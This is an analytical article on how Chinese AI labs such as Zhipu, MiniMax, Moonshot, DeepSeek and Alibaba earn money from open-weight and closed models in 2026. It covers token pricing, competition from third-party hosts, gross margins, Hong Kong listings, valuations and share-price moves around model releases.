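Being first therefore matters, and a developer can make sure it is first by delaying the release of the weights. After Kimi K2.5 came out, some customers offered Moonshot commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to secure enough computing capacity. AI Proem found that labs short of chips preferred customers who would pay full price or sign up for several years, even if others left. One insider compared this to giving up *erguotou*, a cheap liquor, to sell Moutai, which is served at state banquets.

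Subscriptions make prices harder to compare, so a programmer who pays a fixed monthly fee is less likely to notice that another host has cut its price per million tokens. Zhipu sells its programming plan in several versions, and use of the plan grew more than 23-fold between the start of the year and late August. MiniMax credits its own Token Plan with part of the growth in its API business. The risk for the labs is that heavy users cost more to serve than they pay.

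Zhipu argues that open weights help with all this, because it learns from wide use how the model performs on real tasks. It told shareholders that, commercially, "open-source and safety are not cost items". Its argument is only partly true, because if a company uses GLM through another host, the requests go to that host and Zhipu may learn nothing from them.

### DeepSeek raises its prices

In August, DeepSeek tested how much customers would pay for V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone could still download. From August 17, it charged half as much when demand was low as it did at busy times, Lü reported. The busy-time price rose from 3 to 9 yuan per million tokens for uncached input and from 6 to 27 yuan for output.

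For the customer who sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back, with nothing cached, the change looks like this:

| V4-Pro | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 17 | 3,000 yuan | 1,200 yuan | 4,200 yuan (about $620) |
| From August 17, busy times | 9,000 yuan | 5,400 yuan | 14,400 yuan (about $2,130) |
| From August 17, quiet times | 4,500 yuan | 2,700 yuan | 7,200 yuan (about $1,070) |

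The bill more than triples at busy times, but it would have been $2,436 at DeepSeek's original April price, before the launch discount. So DeepSeek had ended a large discount and was still charging slightly less than it had first planned.

Idle chips earn nothing, so it is better to run a customer's large job overnight at half price than to leave them unused. Customers who can't wait either pay more or leave, which frees up capacity for others. Alibaba could raise prices in the same way with a closed model. But because V4-Pro's weights are open, customers who leave DeepSeek can keep using the model through another host.

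Many customers use other hosts. DeepSeek received about 8 per cent of what customers spent on its models through OpenRouter, according to the Epoch AI study published in October. Even at a gross margin of 75 per cent, it made only about $6 in gross profit for every $100 they spent. The study doesn't show whether the price rise reduced DeepSeek's share.

### Hosts that paid nothing

Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash is the clearest example of outside hosts taking a developer's business. When Zhipu published the weights in August, after the free anonymous test, it was already charging low prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

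The next day, twelve providers were selling the model on OpenRouter. Twenty days later there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Over the same period, Zhipu's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Zhipu's traffic fell by 70 per cent, even though total use of the model rose by 17 per cent.

Zhipu had already paid to make the model popular. It served more than 62 trillion tokens during the six-day test. Even if all of them had been ordinary input, they would have been worth about $9 million at the price Zhipu later charged, or about a third of what it spent on selling and marketing in the first half. Serving them probably cost Zhipu less than $9 million, but other hosts got much of the benefit.

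OpenRouter's figures overstate the problem because its users can easily switch hosts. Businesses that sign up directly with Zhipu and programmers with subscriptions don't see 25 other offers on the same page. Flash was also a small, cheap model that hosts could use for free. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much of Zhipu's total revenue is at risk, but they fit the fear that led Alibaba to keep its flagships closed.

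Some hosts have become large businesses. The investor Cynthia Zhang said in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) that Fireworks, which runs Chinese open models for big companies abroad, has passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. That is more than three times Moonshot's ARR in June, although Fireworks has to pay for the chips and presumably sells other models too. Zhang also said that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Genspark, which makes agents, were building their own models on Chinese ones. Depending on the licence, the original developer may receive nothing from such a product, however well it sells.

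Businesses are also turning more to platforms that host models. Fortune cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Of those that paid for AI, 6.1 per cent paid such a platform in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. These platforms also offer non-Chinese open models, so the figure is only a rough guide to demand for Kimi or GLM.

Developers have begun to collect some of this money. Amazon started selling K3 in September and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October. Zhipu is to receive a share of the revenue that depends on use, according to Star Market Daily, a Chinese technology publication that Lee cites. Neither deal's revenue is public.

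### Thin margins

Competition within China makes it harder for labs to earn money from their models. AGI-Signal reports that the price of using the same model in China has dropped from a few yuan per million tokens to a few tenths of a yuan, while customers abroad may pay several times as much. In November, Tencent put its Hy4 flash model on sale at 0.5 yuan for input, 2 yuan for output and 0.02 yuan for cached input, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). At that price, labs can't count on revenue from cached input to cover their other costs.

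MiniMax earned 60.8 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China, but its sales at home grew faster, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, despite low prices there. MiniMax doesn't publish separate margins for China and abroad, so it is unclear whether the growth at home was profitable.

American labs seem to keep much more of what they charge. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earned a gross margin of 85 per cent on its closed Claude Opus 4.8 when sold through its own API. But DeepSeek's estimated margin is nearly as high with open weights, which suggests that low running costs matter as much as control over who sells the model. The gap in sales is even larger. Lee reports that in September the six leading Chinese developers together had about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The six include ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed, so open weights can't account for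 the whole gap.

Zhipu's accounts make it possible to estimate what a higher margin would be worth. The table compares the API's actual revenue in the first half with half a year at the rate it had reached by late August:

| Half-year API revenue | Gross profit at 24.6% | Gross profit at 85% | Research spending in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 825 million yuan (actual) | 203 million yuan | 701 million yuan | 2.13 billion yuan |
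| 5.4 billion yuan (August rate) | 1.3 billion yuan | 4.6 billion yuan | 2.13 billion yuan |

Zhipu's revenue in the first half was too small to cover its research spending, even at Anthropic's margin. At the August rate of sales, a gross margin of about 40 per cent would cover the same spending, if sales held up and research didn't become more expensive. ChinaTalk's argument for closing models is therefore stronger for a lab that already has many customers than for one still looking for them.

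Zhipu may reach a 40 per cent margin without closing any of its models. It reports that the cost of producing a token has fallen by 80 per cent since the beginning of the year, while its average API price has doubled. Those two changes alone would raise the API's margin from 18.9 per cent in 2025 to above 90 per cent. The margin in the first half was much lower, perhaps because most of the savings came late or apply only to some models. If they apply to most of what Zhipu sells, its margin should be much higher in the second half, unless cheaper hosts have forced it to cut its prices.

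## How investors reacted in 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax need investors to fund much of their research until their margins improve, so investors' preferences could lead a lab to close its models even if customers were happy with open ones. In April the Financial Times reported that investors were becoming less enthusiastic about model performance and paying more attention to returns. Many thought that language models were improving only incrementally, and that the real opportunity was in products people would keep using and paying for. According to the newspaper, this made people inside Alibaba more worried about how open models would earn money.

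The article named none of these investors and gave no share prices or funding figures to support the claim. Within days of its publication, Zhipu's shares rose 12 per cent on the morning the company released the open-weight GLM-5.1. Investors evidently still liked a better model, though they may have done so because they expected it to sell.

### Two listings in January

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, and raised HK$4.35 billion ($558 million), according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026). Investors applied for more shares than were on offer, but Caixin Global (2026) reported that some institutions stayed out because of the price. The shares briefly fell below the offer price of HK$116.20, as Zhou noted in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. They then rose more than 12 per cent, and another 20.6 per cent the next day.

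MiniMax listed on January 9 and raised $619 million, according to Malay Mail (2026). Its shares closed at HK$345, more than double the offer price of HK$165 (RTHK, *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut*, 2026).

Both companies needed the money. Caixin Global (2026) reported that MiniMax had a net loss of $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. It planned to spend 70 per cent of the proceeds, about $433 million, on developing large models over the next five years. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development, a rate that would use up the five-year budget in less than nine months.

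A listed company that needs cash can sell more shares, but the lower the share price, the smaller the part of the company its existing owners keep. Suppose a lab with 100 million shares needs $500 million. It would have to sell 10 million new shares at $50 each, or 20 million at $25. Zhipu sold more shares in July, in what Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised on the deal, calls a "significant follow-on offering". Zhipu and MiniMax were also preparing to list in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

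A listed company faces more pressure to show revenue because it must publish accounts that anyone can compare with a competitor's, whereas a private lab can choose which results to show a few investors. But Zhipu could respond to that pressure by raising prices and selling more tokens while keeping its flagship models open, and its shareholders did very well. The company was worth about HK$57.7 billion ($7.4 billion) on its first afternoon of trading. By early September it was worth $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Some of the increase came from issuing new shares, but most must have come from a higher share price.

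### Moonshot's valuation

Moonshot's valuation also rose sharply while it was giving away its weights. Yicai Global (2026) reported that it went from $4.3 billion in late 2025 to $10 billion after a funding round in February. In May, a few weeks after publishing Kimi K2.6, the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026). The venture capital arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led that round.

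Moonshot was looking for more money before the Meituan round closed. Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reported on June 8 that Moonshot wanted up to $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion.

| 2026 | Valuation | ARR at about that time | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $10 billion | $100 million | 100 |
| May | Over $20 billion | $200 million | About 100 |
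| June | $30 billion | $300 million | 100 |
| July | $35 billion | – | – |
| September | $50 billion | – | – |

Each time Moonshot's annual revenue grew by another $100 million, investors added about $10 billion to its value. Private valuations are round numbers and the dates don't match exactly, so the pattern may be partly coincidence. Still, it supports the Financial Times's claim that investors were watching revenue. It doesn't support the claim that labs had to close their models to please investors, because Moonshot earned this revenue from models that anyone could download.

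In July, Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that this was roughly twice the upper end of its original target of $1 billion to $2 billion. AGI-Signal lists a separate June round at $31.5 billion, but the two were probably the same round, so counting both would overstate Moonshot's funding. The June figure is "pre-money", meaning the company's value before the new investment, and adding $3.5 billion gives exactly $35 billion. The target also matches the one Bloomberg had reported in June.

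The July round closed three days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, attributed investors' enthusiasm largely to Silicon Valley's interest in K3. American developers could adopt the model quickly because American hosts offered it. However, K3 was also the first model for which Moonshot charged large hosts, so investors may have been attracted by its popularity, the new source of income, or both.

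Moonshot was considering a Hong Kong listing by March, hoping to take advantage of investors' fascination with AI, according to China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026). In early September, Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* confirmed an earlier report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that Moonshot had filed. The company first had to replace its offshore corporate structure with a Chinese one. A confidential filing goes to the exchange but isn't published, so outsiders still can't see Moonshot's profits or losses. According to Kitson's *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026), the company hoped to raise about $3 billion and by October was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027.

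Stock market investors may value Moonshot less generously. In early September they valued Zhipu at about 41 times its ARR. At the same multiple, Moonshot would need an ARR of $1.2 billion to justify a $50 billion valuation, four times what it had in mid-June. Yang calls the valuation "astronomical" in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO*. In *China's Moonshot AI Prepares for $30 Billion IPO in Hong Kong* (2026), China Money Network expects investors to look closely at gross margins, infrastructure spending and customer retention. Cheaper outside hosts could reduce Moonshot's margins and draw away its customers.

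### Were the labs short of capital?

ChinaTalk argued in April that Chinese labs had to close their models, partly because they had much less capital than American labs. This argument was less convincing by the end of July. When the article came out, Zhipu and MiniMax had raised about $1.2 billion from their listings, and Moonshot had raised a similar amount in its latest two rounds. Between May and July, two labs that published their best models raised $12.9 billion, more than five times those amounts combined. Moonshot raised $5.5 billion of this and DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion.

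Outside investors valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion in their first round, though it hardly needed their money. Fortune (2026) points out that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs a hedge fund that could pay for years of research. Beijing had no programme to subsidise open models, but China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, was among the backers of Moonshot, an open-weight lab, in May.

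The labs still had far less capital than their American competitors, as ChinaTalk said. But the funding shows that a Chinese lab could raise billions of dollars while giving away its weights.

Labs that raise capital still need revenue. Moonshot's investors want the company to be worth more when they sell, and at a valuation of 100 times annual recurring revenue they are mostly paying for sales it hasn't made yet. AGI-Signal argues that a revenue-sharing deal with the big American clouds would help show the capital markets that Moonshot has a lasting source of income. The labs could also find it harder to raise money in a market downturn. The Hang Seng Tech index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, fell 7.9 per cent in the week to November 20.

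### Share prices around the releases

Zhipu's shares had the year's largest reaction to a model release. In February the company revealed that an anonymous model on OpenRouter was GLM-5, and AGI-Signal puts that day's rise at more than 38 per cent. Other coverage gives 34 per cent, which may be the closing figure, with the higher number the day's peak. Stock indexes rarely move more than a few per cent in a day, so most of the rise must have been specific to Zhipu. But the company had also raised the price of its programming subscription by 30 per cent that week, and investors may have liked that as much as the model.

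Alibaba's closed releases in early April don't seem to have moved its share price much. Ding, who covered the third of them for Bloomberg, described them as part of Alibaba's effort to make a profit but did not mention a share-price reaction.

In August, Forkast reported that Alibaba's shares rose 7 per cent in Hong Kong and 4.5 per cent in New York after the company released the Qwen3.8-Max weights and licence. The report is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the release, because Forkast gives no source for the figures and doesn't compare them with the wider market, and no major news organisation seems to have connected the rise with the release.

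There is better evidence for November, when Chinese financial outlets recorded both Alibaba's shares and the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main index.

| Hong Kong trading day | Event | Alibaba | Hang Seng | Hang Seng Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Day after the preview of Qwen4-Max | −6.76% | −1.26% | −2.36% |
| November 16 | Qwen4-Max goes on general sale | −0.44% | +0.49% | −0.3% |
| November 17 | Day after general sale | Down over 5% | −1.03% | −1.14% |
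| November 20 | First session after earnings | Up over 3% | −1.89% | −3.78% |

The fall on November 12, reported in JRJ's *港股收盘：恒生科技指数跌超2%* (2026), may have had more to do with chips than with the closed model. AktienCheck's *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026) links that week's drop to reports about American chip rules. The Information had reported that Washington planned to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and Reuters had reported that Alibaba was renting Nvidia chips through a company in Singapore. A threat to Alibaba's supply of computing power would matter much more to its value than the licence of one model.

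Alibaba did slightly worse than the market on the day of the general release, according to Gelonghui's *港股收评：恒指涨0.49%，AI硬科技全线承压* (2026), which also describes chip shares as still suffering from the resignation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Zhipu fell more than 13 per cent and MiniMax more than 18 per cent that day, according to JRJ, which gives no reason. Alibaba's lower prices could draw customers from both companies to Qwen4-Max, but their shares were volatile enough to fall this far without a model release. Zhipu had already fallen 10 per cent and MiniMax more than 8 per cent on the previous trading day, as Chen Pengcheng (陈鹏程, 2026) reported in *恒生科技指数跌超3%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫*. They fell again on November 17, according to Chen's *恒生科技指数跌超1%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫，芯片股走强* (2026). Over the three days MiniMax lost about 30 per cent of its value and Zhipu about a quarter.

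After Alibaba reported earnings on November 19, its American shares jumped before the market opened and then fell, Securities Times reported. The swing is consistent with the mixed results. Revenue was slightly above expectations, but adjusted net profit was 19.9 billion yuan, about a quarter below the estimate of 26.6 billion. Proactive's *Alibaba beats revenue estimates but misses earnings forecasts as AI investment weighs* (2026) linked the shortfall to spending on AI.

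The next day in Hong Kong, Alibaba rose more than 3 per cent while the Hang Seng fell, a gap of about five percentage points, according to Zeng Zijian (曾子建, 2026) in *港股全线回调恒指周跌超5%*. Alibaba beat the technology index by more, partly because NetEase, a games company in that index, fell more than 17 per cent. Investors seem to have forgiven Alibaba's missed profit because its revenue from the cloud and AI was growing quickly. This fits the claim that they wanted returns, if returns include sales growth as well as profit. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed closed models, because the quarter ended more than a month before Alibaba closed its flagship again and the cloud figures include rented chips.

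### Why one day's move says so little

The change in a company's share price after a model release doesn't show on its own whether investors liked the closed licence, because they learn several things at once. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, they learned how good it was, that it cost a quarter less than its predecessor and that they couldn't download it. Suppose the shares rose 8 per cent. The model's quality could have added 10 percentage points and the closed licence 2, while the lower price took off 4. Or quality could have added 14, while the lower price took off 4 and the closed licence took off 2.

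Share prices also react only to news that investors didn't expect. Alibaba had kept its Max models closed for most of their history, so another closed one may not have surprised investors.

The August release came closest to showing how investors reacted to the licence alone. They had known the quality and price of Qwen3.8-Max since August 3, and Alibaba had already promised the weights, so the main news left was the exact licence, with its charge for large hosts. Something other than the release probably caused the 7 per cent rise in Alibaba's shares, because Reuters had reported on August 7 that Alibaba was planning such a charge, and there was very little other news in the release to explain so large a rise for such a large company. If the release did cause the rise, investors may have liked the charge.

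A better test would be for a lab to launch a model, let its share price settle and then unexpectedly change only the model's licence. Comparing the share price move with the market's move that day, over several such changes, could show what investors think of open weights.

### What analysts wanted

Brian Wong, a former Alibaba executive, gave the clearest support for Alibaba's closed models. He told the Financial Times that companies "only building models and relying on APIs or open-source ecosystems" would be in a difficult position. His warning applies to labs that sell closed models through an API as much as to labs that give their models away. Duncan Clark, the consultant who described model revenue as small and low-margin, thought Alibaba was trying to become the "Google of China", with its own cloud, chips and proprietary models, and that agents were giving that plan some momentum.

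Citi's analysts liked Qwen4-Max mainly because it was cheap to use, though an open model could be just as cheap to run. 中金在线's summary of their note, *花旗：阿里巴巴-W(09988)Qwen4-Max发布驱动真实生产力* (2026), cites a lower cost per task and a fall of 24 to 49 per cent in token use on several tests. Citi expected this to bring in more model-as-a-service customers and gradually raise cloud revenue.

Bank of America kept its recommendation to buy Alibaba's shares after that month's fall, with a price target of $178. Before the earnings were released, Morgan Stanley and Citi expected cloud revenue to grow by 52 to 55 per cent, according to AktienCheck. It grew by 53 per cent. In these forecasts, models are a way to sell cloud services, so an open model that brought in enough cloud customers could also satisfy the analysts.

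Investors who saw value in wide adoption could point to Moonshot and Zhipu. AGI-Signal argues for the MIT licence on the grounds that free copies bring developers back to Zhipu's paid API, but Zhipu has lost GLM-5.3-Flash traffic to other hosts, which suggests that fewer may return than it hoped. Goldman Sachs's idea of "paid weights" would let a lab earn something from developers who don't return. Investors put $3.5 billion into Moonshot days after it published K3 and its licence, apparently betting that this approach would work.
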